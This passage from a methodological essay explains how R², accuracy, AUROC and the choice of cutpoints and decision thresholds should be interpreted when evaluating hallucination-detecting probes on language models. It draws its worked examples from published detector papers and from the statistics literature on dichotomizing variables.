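Nested cross-validation prevents this inflation by choosing the settings without the test data. (Bates and colleagues use the same name for their method of correcting margins of error.) The researcher sets aside one of ten folds, runs an ordinary cross-validation on the other nine for every combination of settings, and picks the best. The researcher then refits the probe with those settings on all nine folds, tests it once on the fold set aside, and repeats the process for each of the other folds. With five layers and nine penalties, this takes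 4,510 fits instead of 450 if the inner cross-validation also uses ten folds, which is usually practical for linear probes.

The chosen layer may differ between outer folds. The final R² therefore evaluates the procedure of choosing a layer and fitting a probe to it, not any one layer. With plenty of data, choosing the layer on a single validation set gives the same protection.

### Significance and size

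An R² of 0.271 on 1,006 articles is about eleven standard errors above 0, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, significance depends on the number of examples as well as the strength of the relationship. With 10,000 independent examples, an R² of 0.001 corresponds to a correlation of 0.032, which is 3.2 standard errors above 0 and has a p-value of about 0.002. But such a probe would reduce the typical error by only about 0.05% compared with always predicting the mean.

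The reverse happens in small samples, where R² can be larger but very uncertain. Hawinkel and colleagues predicted leaf blade length on 60 maize plants with an R² of 0.30, higher than the hallucination probe's. The 95% interval ran from −0.15 to 0.74, so the data were compatible with either a useless model or a very good one. Reporting the interval makes both situations clear, whereas "p < 0.01" could accompany an R² of 0.001 or 0.9.

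A small p-value also doesn't show what the probe has learned to detect. If long articles tended to get worse summaries, a probe that had learned only to recognise long articles could pass a permutation test, so researchers need other controls.

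## Translating R² into error, ranking and accuracy

An R² of 0.271 means the probe accounts for 27.1% of the variance in the hallucination scores, which is hard to picture because variance is in squared units. Researchers can convert R² into the reduction in typical error, the chance that the probe ranks two summaries correctly, or its accuracy when the scores are split at a threshold. They can also use these conversions to check whether a reported R² and accuracy are consistent.

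Most of these translations assume that the predictions are calibrated, meaning that summaries with a predicted score of 0.6 have true scores that average 0.6. R² then equals r², so r is √0.271, or 0.52. They also assume that predictions and scores are jointly normal. On a scatter plot, jointly normal data form an oval cloud that is densest in the middle, with errors equally large at every prediction. Hallucination scores can't be exactly normal because they stop at 0 and 1, and this matters quite a lot for the accuracy.

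### Typical error

Rearranging the formula for R² gives the typical error, or RMSE, in terms of the standard deviation of the scores, σ_y:

RMSE = σ_y √(1 − R²)

Always predicting the mean gives an RMSE of σ_y, the standard deviation of the scores, so the probe reduces RMSE by the fraction 1 − √(1 − R²). For an R² of 0.271, that is 1 − √0.729, or about 15%. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.30, RMSE would fall from 0.30 to about 0.26. This conversion follows from the definition of R², so it holds even if the predictions are badly calibrated or the data are far from normal.

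The percentage reduction in typical error is smaller than R² unless the probe is perfect or useless. For low values it is about half of R², and a probe needs an R² of 0.75 to halve the typical error. This percentage is called the index of forecasting efficiency, and Johnston (1993) argues in *Correlation and prediction* that it is a more appropriate way to judge a correlation than r². He was writing for orthodontists, who had begun using computer programs to make predictions from skull measurements. His argument is convincing when someone will act on the predicted value for a single patient or summary.

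### Accuracy at the median, and the order of two summaries

In jointly normal data, r alone determines how often the prediction and the score fall on the same side of their medians. To see why, rescale both so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score is then

y = r ŷ + √(1 − r²) e

where e is normal noise that is independent of the prediction and also has a standard deviation of 1. Now plot each article with ŷ on the horizontal axis and e on the vertical axis. The cloud of points is round, so the share of articles in any wedge that starts at the centre is the wedge's angle divided by 360°.

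The prediction is above the median for every point to the right of the vertical axis. The score is above the median for every point on one side of another line through the centre, which is tilted away from the vertical by the angle whose cosine is r. For r = 0.52 this angle is 58.6°. The probe is wrong about an article only if its point lies in one of the two opposite wedges between the lines. Together they cover 117.3° of the 360°, so the probe is wrong for 32.6% of articles and right for 67.4%. With angles in radians, the general formula is

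accuracy at a median split = 1 − arccos(r)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

SAS's *Compute multivariate normal orthant probabilities* credits Sheppard with showing in 1898 that both variables are below their means with probability 1/4 + arcsin(r)/2π. By symmetry, they are both above their means with the same probability, and adding the two gives the accuracy.

The formula also gives the chance that the probe ranks two randomly chosen summaries correctly, meaning that the difference between its two predictions has the same sign as the difference between the two scores. Both differences are normal with mean zero. Their correlation is still r, because taking differences between independent articles doubles the covariance and both variances. So the probe ranks about 67% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

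*Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations* (Dunlap, 1994) proposed this number as a plainer way to report a correlation. *CL*, Karl Wuensch's teaching notes at East Carolina University, gives Dunlap's example of fathers' and sons' heights, which correlate at 0.40. If Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's. If Joe is taller than average, there is also a 63% chance that his son is. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019) cite a study in which people found such probabilities easier to understand and more useful than traditional effect sizes. Wuensch is not so sure, because people also have some misconceptions about probability.

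A researcher with the data can compute this number without r. Li and Tze (2021), in *Analytic and Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for the Common-Language Effect Size Estimate*, count the examples for which both variables lie on the same side of their means. For a probe, that count divided by the number of examples is its accuracy when both the cut and the decision threshold are at the mean. Their standard error simplifies to √(p(1 − p)/n), the usual formula for an accuracy. Psychologists who report this effect size and machine-learning researchers who report accuracy at a central cut are therefore reporting much the same quantity under different names.

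### AUROC at a median split

The derivation of the AUROC uses two summaries, one with a score y₁ above the median and one with a score y₂ below it. With scores measured from the median, the probe ranks the two correctly when y₁, −y₂ and the difference between the predictions, ŷ₁ − ŷ₂, are all positive.

The two scores are independent, so y₁ and −y₂ have a correlation of 0. Each has a correlation of r/√2 with the difference between the predictions. The √2 appears because half of the variance of that difference comes from the other summary. Weisstein, in *Trivariate Normal Distribution*, gives the probability that three such normal variables are all negative, which by symmetry is also the probability that they are all positive. It is 1/8 plus the sum of the arcsines of the three correlations divided by 4π. Here that comes to

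1/8 + arcsin(r/√2)/2π

A random pair has its first score above the median and its second below it a quarter of the time. Dividing by 1/4 gives the probability of a correct ranking for such pairs:

AUROC = 1/2 + (2/π) arcsin(r/√2)

For r = 0.52, the probe ranks a random "high" summary above a random "low" one 74% of the time. This is higher than the 67% for random pairs because a "high" and a "low" summary tend to have scores that are further apart. In half of all random pairs, both summaries are on the same side of the median, and the probe ranks only about 61% of those pairs correctly.

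The table applies the three formulas to a range of R² values, assuming calibrated and jointly normal predictions.

| R² | r | Reduction in typical error | Pairs ranked correctly, and accuracy at a median split | AUROC at a median split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 2.5% | 57% | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 5% | 60% | 0.64 |
| 0.27 | 0.52 | 15% | 67% | 0.74 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 29% | 75% | 0.83 |
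| 0.80 | 0.89 | 55% | 85% | 0.94 |

A probe with an R² of 0.10 can have an accuracy of 60%. Many readers would dismiss that R² but take some interest in that accuracy, which looks better partly because random guessing already gives 50%. When R² is high, accuracy looks worse, since a probe that explains 80% of the variance still puts 15% of the examples on the wrong side of the median.

### Why the published accuracy is 73%

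For an R² of 0.271, the formula predicts an accuracy of 67.4%, but Suresh and colleagues report 73.0%. In jointly normal data, an accuracy of 73% would require an R² of about 0.44.

Chance is unlikely to explain the 5.6-point gap between the accuracy and the prediction of 67.4%. The accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the prediction has a standard error of about 0.9 points because it is calculated from R², which is itself uncertain. Even if the two errors were independent, the gap would be more than three times its standard error, so at least one of the assumptions is probably wrong.

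The most obvious suspect is the normal distribution. Suppose instead that the scores form two equal clumps, with half of the summaries at exactly 0 and half at exactly 1. Within each clump the probe's outputs follow a normal curve with standard deviation σ, and the centres of the two curves are d standard deviations apart. Each centre is dσ/2 from the overall mean, so the variance of the outputs is σ² within the clumps plus d²σ²/4 between them. The squared correlation with the score is the share of the variance that lies between the clumps:

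r² = (d²/4) / (1 + d²/4) = d² / (d² + 4)

Solving for d gives

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

For r = 0.52, d is 1.22. With the decision threshold halfway between the curves, each centre is d/2 standard deviations from it, on the correct side. The accuracy is therefore Φ(d/2), where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. Φ(0.61) is 0.729, or about 73%, which matches the published figure. (The binomial effect size display, a simpler conversion that adds half of r to 50%, would give 76%.)

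The accuracy rises because the clumps leave no scores near the cut. In a bell-shaped distribution, many scores lie close to the median, where even a small error can put the prediction on the wrong side. These small errors add little to the squared error, so they hardly affect R², but each misclassification lowers accuracy as much as any other.

Distributions between these extremes give accuracies between 67% and 73%. The next table also uses an R² of 0.271, under the assumption that the probe's output is the true score multiplied by a constant, plus normal noise with the same variance for every article.

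| Shape of the scores | Accuracy at the median |
| --- | --- |
| Bell curve | 67.4% |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 69.3% |
| U-shaped, crowded towards both ends (arcsine distribution) | 70.2% |
| Two equal clumps | 72.9% |

With this kind of noise and a threshold that corresponds to the cut, accuracy for a given R² is highest when the scores form two equal clumps. The published accuracy is therefore at this limit. The true accuracy could be a few points lower, which would fit a U-shaped distribution of scores, but scores piled up at both ends would fit better.

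#### How the scores are really distributed

The two-clump calculation is only an illustration, because the distribution of scores can't be worked out from the reported pair of numbers alone. The average of 0.91 among the 252 worst summaries is a hint. The top quarter would average 0.875 if the scores were spread evenly, 0.95 with the U-shape in the table, and 1 with two exact clumps. So the scores do not form exact clumps at 0 and 1, but they may crowd towards the top. A single hump high on the scale could also produce 0.91, and this average doesn't cover the lower half of the scores.

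Switching off ten features cut the scores of three summaries in the paper's appendix by between 0.74 and 0.95, but lowered the average score of the 252 worst summaries by only 0.19. The score seems to jump often from one end of the scale to the other, as scores from judge models trained on yes-or-no labels tend to do, although the researchers chose those three summaries as examples of corrected hallucinations, so they are not a representative sample. A histogram of all 1,006 scores would show whether most lie near the ends of the scale, and anyone can make one by running Gemma and HHEM on the public articles.

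#### Poor scaling and separate classifiers

Poor calibration could also account for part of the gap. Predictions that vary too much lower R² but not accuracy at the median, since stretching predictions away from their median moves none of them across it. This is plausible for a probe fitted to 16,384 features, because overfitted probes often make predictions that are too extreme. If the predictions had the right mean and a standard deviation 0.9 times that of the scores, an R² of 0.271 would correspond to a correlation of 0.60 instead of 0.52, by the formula that relates R² to r². The expected accuracy in jointly normal data would then be 70.5%, more than halfway to the published figure. Reporting the squared correlation alongside R² would show whether this had happened.

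The 73% may not come from the same probe. Suresh and colleagues describe it as the result of "binary classification" but don't specify whether they put a threshold on the regression's predictions or trained a separate classifier on the "high" and "low" labels, as Kossen and colleagues did for semantic entropy. They also don't state which layer the result came from. A classifier trained on the labels only has to predict whether each score is high or low, not how extreme it is.

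This explanation is limited, though. If the features and the scores were jointly normal, the most accurate classifier would be the best regression with a threshold at the median, so a separate linear classifier could beat the thresholded regression by a wide margin only if the regression was poorly fitted. If the regression was well fitted, such an advantage must come from data that are not normal, and the explanation would again be the shape of the scores. The published code should show which procedure the researchers used.

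An AUROC for the same predictions would help distinguish these explanations. It would be 0.81 for two clumps with d = 1.22, using the formula Φ(d/√2), and 0.74 for jointly normal data with an R² of 0.271. The clump formula comes from McGraw and Wong. In their example, recounted by East Carolina University, men averaged 69.7 inches tall and women 64.3, a difference of 2.0 standard deviations, so a random man is taller than a random woman 92% of the time.

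### Converting an AUROC into R²

The clump formulas can also convert AUROC to r², which lets us compare the summaries with the benchmarks where answers are either right or wrong, for which Suresh and colleagues report AUROC. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the layer 11 probe reached an AUROC of 0.708. Solving 0.708 = Φ(d/√2) gives a d of 0.77. If half of the answers were wrong, r² would be d²/(d² + 4), or about 0.13. The same calculation gives an r² of about 0.04 for TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, where the AUROC was 0.611 on the version with one correct option per question. For CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, the AUROC of 0.539 for exact matches converts to an r² of less than 0.01.

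These conversions depend on how common wrong answers are. McGrath and Meyer point out in *When Effect Sizes Disagree* that r, unlike d, is sensitive to the proportions of the two groups, and that this can change a study's conclusion. If a share q of the answers is wrong, the 4 in the formula becomes 1/(q(1 − q)). With 20% wrong, the TriviaQA result corresponds to an r² of 0.09 instead of 0.13, although the probe separates right from wrong answers just as well.

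AUROC doesn't change with the proportions. Smithson's *The Receiver Operating Characteristic Area Under the Curve (or Mean Ridit)* lists this, along with robustness to outliers, among the arguments for using it as an effect size. It is the safer choice for comparing yes-or-no tasks with different error rates. By the calculations above, the summaries would have an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.81, so the TriviaQA result of 0.71 is not as far behind as the R² values of 0.13 and 0.27 suggest.

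### Accuracy is not a second piece of evidence

When the assumptions hold, R² determines the accuracy at a median split exactly, apart from sampling error. If only the shape of the score distribution is uncertain, R² still determines the accuracy to within a few percentage points. A paper that reports both numbers has therefore mostly reported the same result twice, so a reader unimpressed by an R² of 0.27 has no reason to be more impressed by the accompanying accuracy of 73%.

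In unusual data, R² and accuracy can correspond even less closely. Li and Tze simulated pairs of variables in which one variable affects which side of its mean the other falls on, but not how far from the mean it lies. When each variable is normally distributed and 75% of the pairs fall on matching sides, r² is only about 0.10, whereas jointly normal data would need an r² of 0.50 for the same match rate. A probe could behave like this if it detected whether a summary was bad but not how bad. *A user friendly effect size* (2019) also found in simulations that, when the data were not normal, r gave biased estimates of the proportion of one group's scores that exceed the other group's mean. Researchers who have the individual predictions should therefore count the correct ones and keep the formulas for papers that report only R².

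Accuracy can add information to R² about the shape of the scores or the kind of mistakes the probe makes. It can't confirm that the probe has found a real signal of hallucination, because both figures come from the same articles, features and HHEM scores. A bias in HHEM or a reliance on article length could raise both. Independent support would have to come from new articles or a different judge of the summaries.

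## Choosing a cut and reading the accuracy it gives

Suresh and colleagues split their hallucination scores at the median, so always giving the same answer would be right half the time, and their probe's 73% accuracy is clearly better. For another experiment in the same paper, they picked out the 252 worst summaries. If they had labeled only those summaries "high", always answering "low" would have been right 75% of the time, and an accuracy of 73% would have been worse than that.

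Accuracy also depends on the decision threshold, the output value above which the probe classifies a summary as "high". Moving this threshold changes the probe's predictions but not the true labels, which depend on the cut.

### One probe at two cuts

A calibrated probe with an R² of 0.271 has a correlation of r = 0.52 between its predictions and the scores. If the predictions and scores are jointly normal, the probe's accuracy at a median split is 67%, by the arcsine formula. The majority baseline, the accuracy of always predicting the more common class, is 50%.

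Now suppose the researcher calls the worst fifth of the summaries "high", and the probe flags the fifth with the highest predictions. Out of 1,000 summaries, 200 are high, the probe flags 200, and about 90 are in both groups. The probe misses 110 high summaries, wrongly flags 110 low ones and correctly leaves the other 690 unflagged. Its accuracy is 78%, 11 points higher than at the median, but the majority baseline has risen 30 points to 80%.

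The probe is still useful at this cut. Someone checking 200 summaries would find about 40 high ones (20%) by picking at random and 90 (45%) by following the probe. The majority baseline finds none. It has higher accuracy only because most summaries are low and accuracy counts a missed hallucination and a false alarm equally.

### Moving the decision threshold

The obvious rule is to flag every summary whose predicted score is above the cut. With a calibrated probe, this flags far fewer summaries than actually score above it, because the predictions vary only about half as much as the scores. Only 5% of the predictions are above a cut that 20% of the scores exceed. The table compares this rule with three others, using the same probe, 1,000 summaries and cut.

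| What the probe flags | Flagged | High ones caught | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 80% | 50% | – | 0% |
| Predictions above the cut | 53 | 32 | 81% | 57% | 60% | 16% |
| The top fifth of predictions | 200 | 90 | 78% | 65% | 45% | 45% |
| Summaries with at least a 20% chance of being high | 407 | 142 | 68% | 69% | 35% | 71% |

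Recall is the share of high summaries that the probe flags, and precision is the share of flagged summaries that are high. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of low summaries that the probe doesn't flag, so a probe that gives every summary the same label scores 50% wherever the cut is.

Flagging predictions above the cut gives the highest accuracy this probe can reach here, but that is only one point better than flagging nothing, and it misses 84% of the high summaries. The rule with the best balanced accuracy has the worst accuracy of the four. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), which defines the usual metrics for this kind of detector, notes that all metrics based on yes-or-no decisions depend on the threshold. Readers therefore need to know the threshold to interpret a reported accuracy.

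The right threshold depends on how bad it is to miss a high summary compared with raising a false alarm. If a miss is k times as bad, the probe should flag a summary when its chance of being high is above 1/(1 + k). When the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which maximises accuracy. When k = 4, the threshold is 20%, as in the last row of the table. That threshold also maximises balanced accuracy, because there are four low summaries for every high one. Someone who reports balanced accuracy at this threshold is implicitly treating a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm, which may or may not be what users want.

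AUROC doesn't depend on a decision threshold, so it is 0.76 for all four rules. For the same probe it was 0.74 with the cut at the median. It is higher here because the worst fifth of the summaries differ more from the rest than the lower half does from the upper half. Because this change is small, AUROC is better than accuracy for comparing studies that used different cuts.

But AUROC can make a detector for something rare look more useful than it is. The rule that flags the top fifth catches 45% of the high summaries and wrongly flags 14% of the low ones. If those two rates stayed the same in a collection where only 5% of summaries were high, just 15% of the flagged summaries would be high. AUROC does not reflect this problem, because it does not depend on how common high summaries are. For imbalanced data, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* prefers the area under the precision-recall curve,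 which plots precision against recall over all thresholds. The baseline for this area is the share of high cases, so 0.4 would be poor at a median split but very good if only 5% of cases were high.

### Raising the accuracy without improving the probe

#### Dropping the middle

A researcher might keep only the top and bottom quarters of the scores, arguing that summaries near the median are neither good nor bad. For the probe above, this raises accuracy from 67% to 77%, AUROC from 0.74 to 0.85 and the squared correlation from 0.27 to 0.41. The probe is the same, but the researcher has removed the middle half of the examples, on which its accuracy was only 58%.

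Psychologists call this the extreme-groups approach. East Carolina University's *Dichotomizing Continuous Variables* collects statisticians' mostly scathing answers to a question about it. One of the statisticians, Werner Wittmann, recalls that the psychologist Hans Eysenck often used the approach, and that researchers who later used full distributions could not replicate his results or found much smaller effects. Wittmann adds that comparing a few cases from the far ends of a scale can make a true correlation of 0.10 look like one above 0.40.

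Collecting only extreme examples has some legitimate uses. For a fixed number of examples, it can give a more powerful test of whether any relationship exists, and the same page summarises a 2005 paper by Preacher and colleagues that allows it in exploratory research where data are expensive. Someone paying human readers to rate summaries might reasonably train a probe on clear cases. The test set should still cover the full range, because in practice nobody can drop the middling summaries without already knowing their scores.

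A researcher can, however, use the probe only when its prediction is far from the median. If the researcher keeps only the top and bottom quarters of the predictions, the accuracy is also 77%, because the joint normal distribution is symmetrical in the two variables. Reporting this 77% is honest as long as the researcher also reports that it covers only half of the summaries. Methods sections can describe the two procedures in similar words, so readers may need to check whether the researchers selected on the prediction or on the true score.

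#### Tuning the threshold on the test set

Accuracy also rises if the researcher tries every decision threshold on the test data and reports the best result. For the probe above at a median split, by a rough calculation, the gain is about one percentage point with 1,006 test articles and four with 100. The gain is larger for a useless probe. If its scores are pure noise and half the examples are labelled high, the best threshold gives an average accuracy of about 53% with 400 examples and 56% with 100.

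*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) compares hallucination detectors on three language models and four datasets of 400 items, about half truthful and half hallucinated. The labels were already binary, so they needed no cut. The probes used a fixed decision threshold of 0.5. The other signals used the threshold with the highest Youden's J, which is recall plus the share of negatives correctly classified, minus one. Maximising J is the same as maximising balanced accuracy.

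One of those other signals was the EigenScore, which measures how much a model's internal states differ across ten sampled answers. Over the twelve combinations of model and dataset, its AUROC averages 0.500, which is chance, but its accuracy averages 53.4% and never falls below 50.3%. For Llama on TruthfulQA, the AUROC was 0.433, worse than guessing, and the accuracy was 52.8%. Aiersilan doesn't specify which data the thresholds came from. An uninformative signal would average about 53% if its threshold were tuned on the same 400 items it was scored on.

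The fixed threshold of 0.5, by contrast, seems to have lowered the probes' accuracy. On a synthetic set of simple facts, the linear probe for Llama had an AUROC of 1.00, so some threshold would have separated true from false almost perfectly, but its accuracy at 0.5 was 93.3%. The main result still holds, because the probes beat the EigenScore by more than 0.35 in AUROC in every comparison. If the methods were closer, tuning the threshold for one and fixing it for the other could determine which appeared more accurate.

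*Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) properly picks the threshold from the ROC curve on validation data, then applies it to the test set and reports balanced accuracy. In *D-Score*, Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026) report results for each model's best-performing layer and a selected threshold, but say that a deployed detector should fix both on a separate calibration set.

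Their results also show why every thresholded metric needs its own baseline. The D-Score is the number of independent directions a model's activations spread across while it reads a text, and a high score is taken as a sign of hallucination. On the FAVA benchmark with Llama-3-8B, it had an AUROC of 0.67, an accuracy of 65.6% and an F1 score of 68.6%. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. The reported percentages fit a test set of 334 texts, half of them hallucinated. Calling every text in such a set hallucinated gives a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%. The D-Score's F1 is only two points above that baseline, while its accuracy is nearly 16 points above the accuracy baseline of 50%. For anyone thinking of running the detector on real traffic, the most useful of the four reported figures is probably the detection rate at a low false alarm rate. When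 Raimondi and colleagues allowed about 5% false alarms, the D-Score detected 18% of the hallucinated texts.

### What a cut throws away

Statisticians have objected for decades to cutting continuous variables, mainly because it discards information. After a median split, summaries that score 0.49 and 0.51 can end up in opposite groups, while those that score 0.51 and 1.00 are treated as the same.

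Once a normally distributed score is rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its top half averages √(2/π), or about 0.80, and its bottom half averages about −0.80. Replacing each score with the average of its half leaves a variance of 2/π, so the label keeps about 64% of the original variance. The probe's predictions are related to the label only through the score, so their squared correlation shrinks by the same factor, from 0.271 with the score to 0.173 with the label.

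For a cut anywhere else, the factor is

h² / (pq)

where p and q are the shares of scores above and below the cut, and h is the height of the normal curve at the cut. An 80/20 split gives 0.28²/0.16, or 0.49, which reduces the probe's 0.271 to 0.13. Labelling only the top 5% as "high" gives 0.22 and reduces it to 0.06. An R² of 0.06 for predicting a rare label could therefore come from a probe that is just as good as one with an R² of 0.27 for the underlying score.

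Jacob Cohen drew attention to this loss in 1983, and MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues extended the analysis in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (2002). They mostly cut the predictor, but correlation is symmetrical, so the arithmetic is the same for cutting the target. Cutting both at the median reduces the correlation to 2 arcsin(r)/π, which is 0.35 for this probe. Cohen had assumed that the second cut would multiply the correlation by 0.8 again, and MacCallum and colleagues corrected this. Doubling the probe's accuracy of 67.4% and subtracting one also gives 0.35, so reporting accuracy at a median split amounts to reporting the correlation after both cuts.

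They illustrate the effect of splitting with 50 observations from a population where the true correlation is 0.40. The sample correlation was 0.30, with a p-value of 0.03. Splitting the predictor at its median reduced the correlation to 0.21 and raised the p-value to 0.15, and splitting both variables left a correlation of 0.06 and a p-value of 0.78. Splitting the predictor lowers such a study's chance of detecting the relationship from 84% to 63%, the same as for an unsplit study with 32 observations. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, likewise compare a median split to throwing away a third of the data.

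A median split reduces the statistical power of 1,006 articles to roughly that of 640 with continuous scores. With an R² of 0.271, that is still enough to show that the probe beats chance. The loss matters more for small differences, such as those between neighbouring layers, because two layers that R² could tell apart may have accuracies with overlapping confidence intervals.

A cut also hides the shape of a relationship. A probe might distinguish faithful summaries from mediocre ones but not mediocre from terrible ones, and its accuracy at the median would not show this. Altman and Royston suggest using four or five groups if groups are necessary, since the loss of information is then quite small. Four equal groups of a normal score keep 86% of the variance, by the same calculation as for the median split.

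They are most critical of "optimal" cutpoints, where the researcher tries several cuts and keeps the one with the most convincing result. This makes the estimated effect too large and its confidence interval too narrow. A researcher does this by trying cuts at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and reporting the best accuracy, and the higher baseline at an uneven cut makes that accuracy look even better.

### The defence of median splits

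Iacobucci, Posavac and colleagues (2015) argue in *Toward a more nuanced understanding of the statistical properties of a median split* that critics have gone too far in warning that splitting two correlated predictors can make an irrelevant one look significant. They point out that the best-known demonstration used 16 invented observations in which one predictor correlated with the outcome at 0.996. In their own simulations, they varied the sample size and the correlations among two predictors and an outcome, drawing 10,000 samples for each of 375 combinations.

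They conclude that the false positives come from correlation between the predictors. In a typical consumer experiment, researchers assign one factor at random and split one measured trait, so the two are unrelated and the problem does not arise. The split still makes the trait's effect look weaker, but they regard this as a conservative error that a larger sample can fix. Results from two groups are also easier to explain to readers.

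The argument about false positives seems right for the design they describe. Their further claim that the split is then "as good as a continuous variable" is hard to reconcile with the weaker effects in their own simulations. Low power also does harm when journals mostly publish significant results, because a larger share of those results are false. Suppose one tested relationship in ten is real and the significance level is 5%. About 35% of the significant results would be false with the 84% power from MacCallum and colleagues' example, and 42% with the 63% power left after a median split.

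Being able to split a variable also gives researchers a second chance at a strong result. MacCallum and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of 50 from a population with a correlation of 0.30. Splitting one variable lowers the true correlation, but in 2,430 of the samples it happened to raise the observed one. A researcher who tries both analyses and keeps the stronger result will sometimes mistake a chance increase for a real pattern.

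The defence has little bearing on probes because it concerns tests of whether an effect exists in an experiment, while a paper about a probe usually has to show how well the probe predicts. A procedure that reliably shrinks the measured relationship is a poor choice for showing this, even if it never produces a false positive.

### When a cut is justified

The clearest reason to choose a particular cut is that a real decision depends on it. If an editor will send every summary that scores above 0.5 back for rewriting, the probe only needs to predict which side of 0.5 a summary falls on, and errors that don't change the side don't matter. The cut should then be 0.5, whatever share of the summaries it labels "high", and the decision threshold should depend on how bad it is to send back a summary wrongly compared with keeping one wrongly.

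A cut also does little harm when the scores form two clumps with almost nothing between them. MacCallum and colleagues accept that discarding differences within groups could be beneficial if the true variable has only two values and those differences are just error. However, East Carolina University's page expresses doubt about most claims that a variable has only two values, such as the division of people into "Type A" and "Type B" personalities. For a hallucination score, a researcher can easily check for two clumps by counting how many summaries change label when the cut moves from 0.3 to 0.7. The cut hardly matters if 3% change, but the researcher needs a reason for the value chosen if 40% do.

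The third justification for a threshold is that earlier work has established it, as with the body mass index of 25 that doctors use to define "overweight". For a judge model, the equivalent would be the score that best separated summaries that human readers rated faithful from those they rated unfaithful, in data other than the probe's test set.

A median split has none of these justifications, though it gives a convenient 50% baseline. Its main drawback is that "high" means something different in each dataset. For example, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B trivia questions with and without a passage containing the answer. Adding the passage cut the average semantic entropy of the model's answers from 1.84 to 0.50 and raised its accuracy from 26% to 78%. A median split within each condition would label half of the questions "high" both times, even though the model was far more certain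 with the passage.

Median splits also produce unequal classes when many scores are tied at the median. If 60% of questions have an entropy of exactly 0, the median is 0, only 40% of questions are above it, and the majority baseline is 60%. Papers should therefore report the actual share of "high" examples as well as the rule that produced it.

### How semantic entropy probes choose the cut

Kossen and colleagues looked for the cut that best divides the entropies into two tight groups. For each candidate value γ, they computed the average entropy on either side and added up the squared distances from those averages:

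Σ_low (H − mean of low)² + Σ_high (H − mean of high)²

They then took the γ with the smallest total. Regression trees choose their splits in the same way.

Suppose six questions have entropies of 0, 0, 0.33, 0.69, 1.97 and 2.30. A median split puts 0.69 in the high group, far from the other two values, and the squared distances from the group means total 1.52. Moving the cut above 0.69 reduces the total to 0.38. Choosing the cut that minimises this total requires no human judgement about what counts as high entropy. It also uses only the target scores, so the probe's performance can't influence the choice. But this method produces a cut even when the data have no natural groups. For a normal distribution, the cut falls at the mean, which is also the median.

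The choice of cut made little difference to their results. They also tried an even split for Llama-2-70B's long answers, and it performed almost as well. But they judged their probes by AUROC, which changes little with the cut, so accuracy might have shown a larger difference.

For most of the long-answer experiments, they also dropped training examples between the 55th and 80th percentiles of entropy, which improved performance slightly. This resembles the extreme-groups approach, but it is fair because they filtered only the training data, so the test set still contained the ambiguous cases.

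*SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025), a later system, shows a risk in treating such a probe as a measure of entropy itself. It trains probes on the high and low labels, then uses the predicted probability of "high" as the semantic entropy at each point in the network. One of its scores is the change in this value between the input and output of a feed-forward layer, a component that researchers associate with stored knowledge.

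Logistic regression computes a weighted sum and converts it to a probability between 0 and 1, here the probability of high entropy. The conversion keeps the order of the sums but not their spacing. If the sum rises from 0 to 1, the probability goes from 0.50 to 0.73, but if it rises from 3 to 4, the probability goes only from 0.95 to 0.98. The same change inside the network therefore looks about eight times smaller in the second case, and where this shrinking happens depends on the cut. Training the probe on the entropy values or taking differences between the weighted sums would avoid this problem.

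### When the cut decides what counts as correct

Many detectors have no hallucination score to predict. Researchers ask a model questions with known answers, compute how uncertain it seems, and test whether the uncertainty is higher for wrong answers. They often still use a cut, because they grade free-form answers as right or wrong by setting a threshold on a continuous measure of similarity to a reference answer.

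A common measure is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference. Dividing the length of this sequence by the length of the answer gives precision, and dividing it by the length of the reference gives recall. ROUGE-L usually combines the two into an F1 score. *Semantic Density* (2024) counts an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score is above 0.3.

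Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris". The recall is 1, but the precision is 1/6, so the F1 is 0.29 and a cut of 0.3 marks the answer wrong. If the reference is "in Paris, France" and the model answers "in Rome, Italy", the two share one word out of three. The F1 is 0.33, so the same cut marks this answer correct. A cut of 0.2 would accept both answers and a cut of 0.4 would reject both.

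Several studies have varied this cut. *Semantic Density* tried values from 0.1 to 1.0, and its new uncertainty measure came first throughout. *Probabilities Are All You Need* (2025) tried cuts from 0.1 to 0.5, and its own method was also always best. However, the size of the lead in *Semantic Density* depended on the cut, because a stricter cut generally raised the new measure's AUROC and lowered that of most rivals. Both papers were also promoting their own methods, and their tests varied only the cut, not the similarity measure.

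*Uncertainty in Language Models* (2024) varied the cut for several similarity measures and found that comparisons between uncertainty methods became inconsistent. It measured the area under the precision-recall curve and the area under a curve that shows how accuracy changes as a system rejects its most uncertain answers. Both metrics depend on the share of answers that count as correct, which changes with the cut.

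*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) tested how far a researcher could exploit this freedom. For each uncertainty method, it searched for the grading rule (the similarity measure, its settings and the cut) that made the method look best. This search could move individual methods into the top three on question-answering datasets. The paper also found that ROUGE, a related measure called BLEU, and a language model acting as judge disagreed substantially about which answers were correct.

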